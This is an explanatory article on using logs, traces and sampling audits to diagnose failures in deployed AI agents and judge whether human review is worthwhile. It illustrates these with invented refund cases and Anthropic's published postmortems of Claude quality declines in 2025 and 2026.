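# Using logs and monitoring to diagnose failures in deployed AI systems and to detect over-automation

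## What logs record and how they separate causes of failure

Logs are time-stamped records that a computer system writes as it runs. When a deployed AI system, such as a customer-service assistant or a program that screens insurance claims, gives a wrong answer or takes a harmful action, investigators read its logs to find the cause. Managers can also use the logs to judge whether they have let the system act alone on more cases than its error rate justifies.

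Finding the cause of a failure is harder in AI systems than in ordinary software. A conventional program often stops with an error message close to the faulty line of code. Many AI systems are agents, programs in which a large language model chooses, step by step, which tools to use (a search, a database query, a payment) and acts on the results. An agent can produce a wrong result without any error message. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a bad decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have relied on it.

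### Logs, traces, audit trails and monitoring

Much of the vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for records of running software. OpenTelemetry's *Logs* defines a log as a timestamped text record with metadata, which are labels that describe the event.

A single log entry rarely explains much. A trace links the entries of one task, from the request through each model call and tool call to the result. In OpenTelemetry's *Glossary*, a trace consists of spans, each of which represents one operation, and parent-child links show which operation started which. A shared identifier ties the entries together, and without one, somebody has to match up the log files afterwards. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each of five agents wrote its own log, so following one request meant joining the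 logs of every agent it had reached. The resulting traces let engineers connect a wrong answer to the routing decision, tool call or model call that led to it.

An audit trail is a protected record of who or what did, saw or approved something, which others can check later. The definitions in the glossary entry *audit trail* from NIST, the US standards institute, centre on a chronological record from which a reader can reconstruct the activities that led to an event. For language models, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that the record should include approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside technical events, in a form that exposes any later tampering.

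Monitoring means continuously measuring a running system and sending alerts when a measure leaves its expected range. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from intervention, which covers correcting an output, halting a process or retraining the system. Monitoring might show that refund complaints doubled on a Tuesday, but someone has to read the traces of individual complaints to find out why.

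### What a useful trace holds

An investigator needs enough in the trace to run the task again, and enough to see who let the result through. For a system built on a language model, that means roughly the following:

- the version of the model that answered, and the version of the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user's request);
- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, and the random seed;
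- the user's input and the earlier messages in the conversation;
- the documents or database rows that the system retrieved, with their dates or version numbers;
- each tool call, with its arguments and its result;
- the credentials behind each call, i.e. the account or access key and what it permits;
- the output;
- the reviewer, the time the reviewer spent, and the decision, with a reason if the reviewer changed or rejected the output.

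The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which the project has since moved to its own repository, covers most of the technical items. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, which helps when an intermediary has routed the request to a different model. But it has no field for a credential, a reviewer, or the length or outcome of a review, so an organisation that adopts the list will have to add those fields itself.

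Research systems have a similar gap. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging methods keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. They explain that software can copy inputs and outputs as they pass through, but a developer has to deliberately expose reasoning and attach permissions. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds to this list the identity of the agent that took each step and the decisions of guardrails, the automatic checks that can block an input or an action.

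An agent can fail even when every status code reports success. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent told to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the old appointment too early and then finds no free slot, but every tool call returns "success". In another example, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it, and every step is again marked as complete. Only a trace with the actual inputs, outputs and order of actions would reveal either mistake.

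A system's final state can also mislead. Wang, Pei and colleagues ran 96 trials of small workflows, such as order processing, and put a deliberate fault in most of them. When the agent repaired its work after a failed final check, the end result was correct in 99% of trials, but half of the trials included an unsafe operation along the way. If an agent modifies the wrong order and then restores it, the mistake is visible only in the record of updates.

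Fuller traces are likely to hold more personal data. OpenTelemetry warns of this for messages and tool arguments and allows developers to filter or truncate messages, but a later rerun may need the content they removed. Storing a document's identifier and version instead of its text helps, provided the old version remains available.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for change history with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months after the chatbot's launch. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version the chatbot was using at the time, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

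### Four sources of failure

With such records an investigator can sort failures by where they arose:

- A defect is a fault in the model, the code around it or the servers that run it.
- A prompt failure arises when the instructions themselves are wrong, outdated or incomplete, and the model follows them.
- A data-access failure arises when the system reads missing, stale or wrong data, or holds permissions it should not have.
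- A failure of human review arises when a person checks an output or action and lets an error through.

Different causes of failure need different repairs. Engineers can roll back a faulty release within the hour, but a rollback does not restrict an access key with too many permissions or reduce the workload of a reviewer with 400 cases a day.

One incident can have several sources, because they lie along the same path from request to result. A reviewer can only miss an error that something else has produced, so a failed review nearly always involves another failure. Reviewers also sometimes create errors by changing a right answer, which Gaube and colleagues count among the risks of oversight. The sources can also overlap. If a bug in a nightly job stops a document store from updating, for example, the defect causes the assistant to read stale data. Investigators should record both the defect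 and the stale data, because fixing the job and refreshing the data are separate tasks.

Gaube and colleagues warn about a kind of review failure in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. If a log entry reads only "approved by J. Smith", an investigator cannot tell whether Smith was careless or lacked those means. The log also needs to show what Smith could see on the screen, how long the review lasted and whether Smith had the authority to reject.

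### An invented example: the expired refund policy

In an invented case, a clothing shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 on 1 March. On 9 March a customer asks the shop's support assistant whether she can return a coat she bought 45 days earlier. The assistant drafts a reply saying she has 60 days, an employee approves the draft, and the customer sends back the coat. Each of the four sources could explain the reply, and each would leave different evidence.

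| Source | Log entry that raises the suspicion | Replay or test |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The assistant retrieved the current 30-day policy and the prompt is correct, yet the reply gives 60 days | Run the same request on the previous release; the error disappears |
| Prompt | The system prompt in force on 9 March contains the sentence "Customers have 60 days to return an item" | Delete that sentence and change nothing else; the error disappears |
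| Data access | The retrieval step returned the policy that expired on 28 February, or the assistant's account was refused access to the new one | Substitute the current policy for the retrieved one; the error disappears |
| Human review | The employee approved the draft after four seconds and never opened the policy | Mix the same draft into ordinary work, with the policy on screen and more time; reviewers now catch it |

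A replay reruns a logged task with one thing changed to see whether the failure disappears. An ablation removes one component, such as the sentence in the prompt, to measure its effect. Neither can test the review by rerunning the model, because the employee acted after the model had finished, so testing the review requires human participants.

Now suppose that the shop switched to a new model on 7 March and refund complaints began on 8 March. The shop had also emailed its customers about returns on 7 March, so many more of them were asking. The timing alone can't establish whether the new model caused the complaints or the extra questions exposed an existing error. Replaying a request with the old model can test this. If the old model, given the same prompt and the same expired document, also answers "60 days", then the new model did not cause the error.

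One rerun is weak evidence, though. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and Huo and colleagues point out that the same test may pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system. If the assistant gives the wrong period in 30% of runs and the fix does nothing, a single rerun will still give the right period 70% of the time, but ten reruns in a row will all do so only about 3% of the time. The rerun must also use the documents and tool results stored in the trace, since the live ones may have changed, and it should run in an isolated copy of the system so that it does not issue a second refund.

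Two causes at once can defeat a test that changes one thing at a time. Say the assistant retrieved the expired policy and the prompt also contained the old 60-day sentence. The shop runs each combination 20 times, with these invented results:

| Policy document | 60-day sentence in the prompt | Wrong replies in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | Present | 20 |
| Current | Present | 16 |
| Expired | Removed | 19 |
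| Current | Removed | 0 |

Either cause alone produces the error in most runs, so the shop has to remove both. An engineer who replaced only the document would still see 16 wrong replies and might wrongly conclude that the document was harmless.

In longer workflows, the entry marked as an error often comes from a later step than the one that caused the failure. Wang, Pei and colleagues print a sample log from an automated refund process in which the only error-level line comes from the agent that calls the payment interface. The interface rejected the request because it lacked a required refund reason code. About a third of a second earlier, under the same trace identifier, a warning shows that the agent checking the refund policy had supplied its output under the wrong field names. Rewriting the payment step would therefore repair the wrong component. Their remedy uses checkpoints, which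 are saved copies of the agents' memory and environment, so that engineers can correct the early step and rerun only what followed. Other researchers are trying to automate the search for the responsible step.

### Signs of over-automation

Fixing the refund reply does not settle whether the assistant should answer such questions with so little supervision. Over-automation means letting a system act without effective human judgement on cases where the harm from its errors outweighs the effort of a working review. The idea that people can automate too widely goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 used "automation abuse" to mean automating functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance. A workflow can be over-automated even with a reviewer, if the reviewer approves whatever arrives.

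Several measures from the logs can signal the problem. Each is a fraction, and most misreadings come from forgetting the denominator.

| Signal | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Outputs the reviewer accepted unchanged | All outputs a reviewer checked |
| Override rate | Outputs the reviewer changed or rejected | All outputs a reviewer checked |
| Reversal rate | Decisions overturned | All decisions that someone appealed or re-examined |
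| Average review time | Total time reviewers spent | All outputs a reviewer checked |
| Escalation rate | Cases passed from the system to a person | All cases the system took on |
| Repeat-contact rate | Closed cases in which the customer came back about the same matter within, say, seven days | All cases the system closed |

A high approval rate can mean that the system rarely errs or that the reviewer misses most of its errors. If a system errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches every error, the approval rate is 99%. The rate is the same if the system errs in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches one error in ten. Very short review times can help distinguish the two, since nobody can read a three-page file in four seconds. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the file may just have been open on the screen.

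Reversal rates can mislead because people choose whether to appeal. If 10,000 refusals lead to 100 appeals and 60 reversals, the reversal rate is 60%, but the known errors are 0.6% of all refusals. The appeals don't establish how many of the other 9,900 refusals were wrong. In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations that if reviewers regularly change automated decisions when people challenge them, the system itself may have a performance problem.

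Escalations and repeat contacts are useful where few people appeal. A falling escalation rate may mean the assistant is solving more problems, or that customers can no longer find how to reach a person. If repeat contacts rise at the same time, the second explanation is more likely.

### When a review pays for itself

Four quantities determine whether a review is worthwhile: the probability *p* that the system's output is wrong, the probability *d* that the reviewer catches an error when there is one, the loss *L* from an uncaught error, and the cost *c* of reviewing one case.

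Without review, the expected loss per case is *p* × *L*. With review, the organisation pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, which makes *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is cheaper when

*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

and subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that the review prevents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes an equivalent rule for deciding which scanned documents a person should check. The rule compares the expected loss from accepting a result without review with the cost of review plus the expected loss from errors that remain after it. The paper presents the rule as a design specification and does not test it in use.

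If the probability of an error is 2%, each error loses $500 and each review costs $4, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors prevents 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 = $7 of loss per case, which is more than the review costs. A reviewer who catches only 10% prevents $1 of loss per case, so the review costs more than it saves.

| Cost per case | No review | Review, *d* = 0.7 | Review, *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
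| Errors that get through | $10 | $3 | $9 |
| Review | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| Total | $10 | $7 | $13 |

The $1 benefit in the last column is a reason to replace the failing review rather than abolish it. Abolishing it would save $3 a case, but the unreviewed errors would still cost $10 a case, and a working review would bring the total down to $7. With these numbers, the review pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than 40% of errors ($4 divided by $10). If no affordable change gets reviewers above that rate, the shop can reduce the error rate, limit what the assistant may promise, or return the cases to staff, depending on the cost of each.

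The benefit of review depends on the size of the refund. At the same error rate and with the better reviewer, checking a $20 refund prevents 28 cents of loss, while checking a $5,000 refund prevents $70. It therefore makes sense to review large refunds and let small ones through without review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of an environmental AI system that passes selected cases to a person, found the same pattern when it varied the cost of a missed detection. When a missed detection cost 5 units, review cost slightly more than full automation (0.275 against 0.268 per case). Review cost 19% less than full automation at 10 units and 78% less at 100 units.

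The formula also omits the harm reviewers do when they change correct outputs. If the 70% reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct replies, and each such change also costs $500, the loss is 0.98 × 0.01 × $500 = $4.90 a case. The benefit of review then falls from $7 to $2.10 a case, less than the $4 it costs. The environmental study simulated this effect too. The system was right in 92.7% of cases without review. A simulated reviewer with 95% accuracy raised that to 93.6%, but one with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. With a 70% accurate reviewer, it fell to 84.2%, even though the system allowed for the reviewer's weakness and passed on fewer cases. The simulated reviewer erred at random, whereas real mistakes probably cluster in the hard cases, so the exact figures may not transfer, but it is still plausible that a weak reviewer would lower accuracy.

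### Re-checking a random sample

All of this depends on *p* and *d*, which ordinary logs do not contain. Logs don't mark which outputs were wrong, because the system could not identify those errors when it sent them. Complaints and appeals cover only the errors that people noticed and had the energy to pursue. Alerts about unusual inputs can prompt an investigation, but *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* stresses that only periodic audits against known correct answers can establish the current error rate.

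The method is simple. From all the cases that the system closed without review, the organisation draws a sample at random and asks skilled staff to decide each one afresh, preferably before they see the system's answer. The share of errors in the sample estimates *p*. If the shop re-checks 400 replies and finds 8 errors, the estimate is 2%. A 95% confidence interval by the Clopper–Pearson method, which suits rare errors, runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. (An interval calculated in this way will contain the true rate in at least 95% of such samples.)

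With the 70% reviewer, that range puts the benefit of review anywhere between about $3 and $14 a case, so the shop can't be confident that review is worth its $4 cost. A sample of 2,000 with 40 errors gives the same estimate of 2% but a narrower interval of about 1.4% to 2.7%. The benefit then lies between $5 and $9.50, and the shop can be fairly confident that a working review is worth more than it costs.

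A system can make errors even if a sample of its cases contains none. The rule of three approximates the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate as 3 divided by the number of cases checked, so 300 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 1%. If each error costs $500, the average cost could be as high as $5 per case.

These intervals are valid only if the sample is random. Cases that customers complained about, or that the system marked as uncertain, will contain more errors than the rest. An organisation may deliberately over-sample large refunds, because errors there cost most, but it must then weight the results by how common such refunds are. Many replies based on the same faulty document also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, asks organisations to write down the sampling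 method, the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate. The tolerated error rate is best set before the results come in.

To estimate *d*, an organisation needs a set of known errors. It can re-check a random sample of approved outputs and compare the errors reviewers missed with those they caught, or it can plant errors in the queue. The ICO suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation uses deliberately misleading information to check whether reviewers' input is meaningful. If the shop plants 50 wrong refund replies and its reviewers catch 5, the estimate of *d* is 10%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Even 22% is well below the 40% at which the $4 review would begin to pay for itself.

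## Two declines in Claude's answers, traced to defects, settings and a prompt

When a service with millions of users seems to have become somewhat worse, the cause is harder to find than the cause of a single wrong refund reply, because nobody knows at first which conversations to replay. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has published two accounts of such a search. The first covers August and September 2025, when three server bugs overlapped. The second covers March and April 2026 and concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In both cases, users described one broad decline, but engineers found three separate causes that had affected different people on different dates.

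### Three server bugs in 2025

Anthropic offers Claude through its own API (the interface other programs use to send requests) and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The servers use Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each family of chip needs its own optimised code, so a bug can affect only one group of servers. Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent.

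The oldest bug began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

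The bug affected only 0.8% of messages at first, but people send many messages, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The chances were not independent, though, because the routing was "sticky": once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to get the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a long run of poor answers, while others using the same model on the same day had none.

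On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its API. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens triggered a compiler bug that could drop the most likely token.

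| Defect | Models affected | Where | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, from 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour; on Bedrock 0.18% at the peak; on Vertex AI under 0.0004% | Fix deployed on 4 September, complete on the API and Vertex AI by 16 September |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August; Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Anthropic's API only | Rolled back on 2 September |
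| Likeliest token dropped, from 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's API only | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

A Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's API could have encountered the first two bugs, and perhaps the third, on 31 August. A Sonnet 4 user on Bedrock could have encountered only the misrouting, and rarely, while a Haiku 3.5 user could have encountered only the compiler bug. Combining all their complaints produces what Anthropic described as a confusing mix that pointed to no single cause.

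Splitting the complaints by model, platform and date turns the same differences into comparison groups. If Sonnet 4 gets worse on the API but not on Bedrock in the same week, the fault is probably in the API's servers or their configuration, because both platforms serve the same model. If stray Thai characters start appearing in Opus 4.1 answers on 25 August and stop on the 28th, the investigator can look for a deployment on the first date and a change to the Opus servers on the second.

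The next step is to compare the dates of the symptoms with a record of everything the company changed. This comparison can mislead. In the misrouting case, complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the routing had already been faulty for 24 days. Undoing the change would have brought the share of misrouted requests back towards 0.8% without fixing the defect. Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike with the change, because the change was otherwise standard. The record therefore has to include routine operations, and investigators have to be willing to consider them as causes.

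### An old workaround and a hidden bug

The compiler bug has the longest history of the three. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround.

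In August 2025 the engineers found what they thought was the root cause. The model calculated its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32-bit numbers for speed. Two operations running at different precision could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token could then drop out of consideration. The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They also removed the December workaround, which seemed no longer necessary.

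It had been hiding a second bug. Claude is too large for one chip, so sorting the probabilities means coordinating many chips, and to save time the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The approximation was supposed to err only among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The August rewrite correctly fixed one fault but triggered another. An engineer who compared the timing of the symptoms with the change record would have found the rewrite, and rolling it back would have stopped the errors, but the faulty code was older and in a different place.

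The bug was also hard to reproduce. Anthropic found that the error varied with the batch size, the operations that ran before or after it, and whether debugging tools were on. Batch size is the number of requests a server processes together, so it depends on what other customers are doing. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. To replay such a failure, an engineer needs the type of chip, the server's software version and the batch size, as well as the prompt, settings and tool results. Even then, the engineer's own tools may make the error disappear. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method and accepted a minor loss of efficiency.

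### Weak evaluations and private conversations

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks before and during a release, and it deployed to small "canary" groups first. None of these steps detected the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a syntax error may see the test fail, correct the line and pass the benchmark, but a user who encountered the same error would have lost time and some confidence.

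A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average. Suppose that misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others (an invented figure, since Anthropic published none). If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.16 points, which few benchmarks could detect. At 16%, it would rise by 3.2 points. An evaluation whose requests never passed through the faulty routing would show no change in either case.

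Anthropic's response was to develop evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software and to run them continuously on production systems. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about 370 test requests give a 95% chance that at least one goes to the wrong server, if each starts a new session to avoid the sticky routing, but the evaluation must also detect that this one answer is worse. The misrouting would be far easier to notice if every trace recorded which group of servers answered and how long the request was, because a simple count would then show short requests on the long-context machines.

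The company's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, in particular those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect customers, many of whom paste in confidential code or personal details, but they also kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Engineers can read submitted feedback, but people submit it when they are annoyed, so engineers cannot use it to measure how common a fault is.

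A company can partly resolve this conflict by treating the fields of a log differently. The server group, software version, model and response time contain none of the customer's words, so engineers can count them across all traffic, find the slice with an unusual error rate, and read text only where a user has handed it over. Automatic checks can also find some faults without a human reader, such as Thai letters in an answer to an English prompt. After the corrupted output, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. But such tests don't catch a plausible answer with bad reasoning, and the engineers still depended on users to report those. Anthropic asked users to keep reporting problems and promised tools for debugging such reports without giving up privacy.

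### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next decline came from Claude Code, the program around the model that assembles the prompt, keeps the conversation history and runs the tools that the model calls. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in this program, which had also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic immediately ruled out the API and the model servers, but finding the causes took much longer. It began looking into reports in early March and at first could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use or its evaluations.

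The earliest change was a deliberate one to Claude Code's effort setting, which governs how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. A dialog in the program explained the change, and the company later made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. One user wrote on Hacker News that he had not known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he spent perhaps a day repairing the damage. Anthropic called the change the wrong trade-off and reversed it on 7 April.

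The setting worked as its designers intended, so a search for bugs would have found nothing. An engineer could find the cause with a trace that records the effort level of each request, by comparing users who kept the default with users who had chosen high effort themselves.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so on each new turn the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. To save computation, Anthropic also caches recently processed text and drops it after a period of inactivity. Engineers decided that if a session had been idle for more than an hour, and its text had left the cache anyway, Claude Code could clear the old reasoning once so that resuming the session took less computation. Instead, after one such pause, the code cleared it on every later turn, with each API request set to keep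 only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude carried on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, which users experienced as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

The same bug made requests miss the cache repeatedly, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too fast. The cache misses could have been a useful lead, because the share of tokens that come from the cache can be measured, while forgetfulness in an answer is a matter of judgement. That share should have fallen in resumed sessions from 26 March.

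The third change arrived on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the line on 20 April.

| Dates in 2026 | Active change | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium effort | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who had kept the default |
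| 26 March to 6 April | Medium effort and the caching bug | The same users, and anyone on these models who resumed a session after an hour |
| 7 to 9 April | Caching bug | People who resumed old sessions |
| 10 to 15 April | None in the current version | People who had not yet installed version 2.1.101, which fixed the caching bug |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limit in the prompt | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

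Three hypothetical colleagues comparing notes on Claude Code in late April would disagree about when the decline began, what it looked like and whether raising the effort setting fixes it. The first keeps every default and leaves her sessions open over lunch. For her, Claude Code got worse on 4 March and again on 26 March, recovered in two steps by 10 April and then declined once more. The second had set the effort to high from the start but also returns to old sessions, and he noticed nothing until 26 March. The third uses high effort and starts a new session each time, so she had no trouble before 16 April. In a daily count of complaints from all three kinds of user, one cause fades as the next sets in, so the curve looks like a single vague decline.

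Grouping the same complaints by effort setting, idle time and version separates them again. If someone with the current version reports a new problem on 12 April, in the gap from 10 to 15 April, none of the three changes can explain it, and the investigator should look for a fourth cause.

People outside the company can do some of this themselves, because Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Code's releases by version and date. A user whose trouble began on 17 April can look up what version 2.1.113 changed that day. Because these release notes cover a program on the user's computer, they would not show a server change such as the load-balancing change of August 2025.

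### A week to confirm the caching bug

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and test sessions rarely sit idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One changed how the servers queued messages, but only for Anthropic's staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. An engineer who tried to reproduce a complaint would therefore have found the software working and might have concluded that the user was mistaken.

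Some customers routinely returned to sessions they had left for an hour or more, which Anthropic called a corner case. Simon Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions on his computer after closing dozens of others. He estimated that he spends more time in them than in new sessions. A test plan based on how developers imagine people working will miss this pattern. Measuring idle times in real sessions would have shown how many users the change could affect.

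The faulty code had also passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the same code changes again. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The newer model may well be a better reviewer, but the test covered only one bug, which the testers already knew about. Anthropic did not report how often either model raises false alarms, which matters for a tool that reads every change. It concluded that reviewers need to see more of the surrounding code and began adding support for this. That conclusion fits this bug, which arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of history, the API and the reasoning feature.

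### Removing the prompt line by line

Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression from the length limit. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt to measure their effects, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit in its next release.

A drop of 3% is hard to detect. Suppose a model passes 70% of coding tasks without the line and 67% with it. If engineers run 500 tasks with each version of the prompt, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3 points in either direction about 30% of the time. They would need roughly 3,800 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number because some of the variation cancels out. An evaluation of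 a few hundred tasks will still tend to miss a harmful line, particularly if its tasks don't call for long explanations.

Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks, or how many lines and evaluations it tried. The number of lines and evaluations matters because the more combinations engineers test, the more likely one is to show a drop by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both may have failed the same few tasks. Weaker evidence was enough to justify deleting the sentence, because deleting it had little downside and leaving it in might have harmed the work of everyone who used the product.

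Ablating one line at a time can also mislead engineers when instructions interact. The company wrote that the line had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. If two instructions do harm only together, removing either will appear to fix the problem. Removing just one will appear to make no difference if each does the harm on its own, as in the refund example. Testing pairs of lines would distinguish these cases, but 40 lines make 780 pairs, so engineers have to test only the combinations they suspect.

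InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relayed a Reddit user's finding that the wording about brevity was still in the system prompt after the announced reversal. The user wrote a script to counteract it and found that the output improved, which InfoQ took as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five kinds of failure at once and one person judged the results, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of the brevity wording. A log of the exact prompt sent with each request would show whether the wording was still there.

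Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, to continue the ablations, and to gradually release any changes that might reduce intelligence. It will also have more of its staff use the exact public version. Its remedies in 2025 had focused on testing the servers, but the 2026 faults were in the program around the model.

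### One engineer's logs

Some customers had investigated before the company published anything. They could do so because Claude Code writes full session logs to the user's own machine. Willison (2025) warned that it deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes a setting.

The best-known outside analysis appeared in a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that post. The logs seem to have belonged to another engineer, Ben Vanik, though press reports treated the data as hers. He published the text as benvanik (2026), under the title *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four software projects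 between 30 January and 1 April.

Its most useful measure is the number of files Claude read for each edit it made. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it. The ratio was 6.6 up to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same periods the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 24.2% and then 33.7%. These are counts of logged actions and do not depend on anyone's mood, which makes them better evidence than a feeling that the model had become lazy. Set beside the known changes, the weekly figures look like this:

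| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January (logs start on the 30th) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Claude begins to decide for itself how long to reason (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default (4 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Claude Code hides the reasoning in all sessions (12 March) |
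| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The reported symptoms match Anthropic's three causes in kind but not in timing, although InfoQ wrote that they align closely. By the week of 23 February, more than a week before the first of the three changes, the ratio had fallen from 6.6 to 3.2, about three quarters of the way to 2.0. The caching bug barely shows in the figures. Something else must account for most of the fall, either in Claude or in the way Vanik used it.

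His use changed in early March, when he went from running 1–3 sessions at a time to running 5–10 or more, across ten projects. A new project may call for more writing and less reading than a mature one. The baseline is also small. Working back from the percentages gives about 1,160 edits in the period up to 12 February, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Separating a change in the model from a change in the work would require comparing similar tasks within a single project, or rerunning February's tasks in March.

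The analysis's count of API requests for February is almost certainly incomplete. It lists 1,498 requests, but Vanik entered 5,608 prompts that month, and a prompt normally requires at least one request. The reported rise to 119,341 requests in March therefore needs caution, as does the claim that much of it was wasted effort by a weakened model. Vanik had also lost his January logs. He blamed Claude, but the 30-day clean-up may have deleted them.

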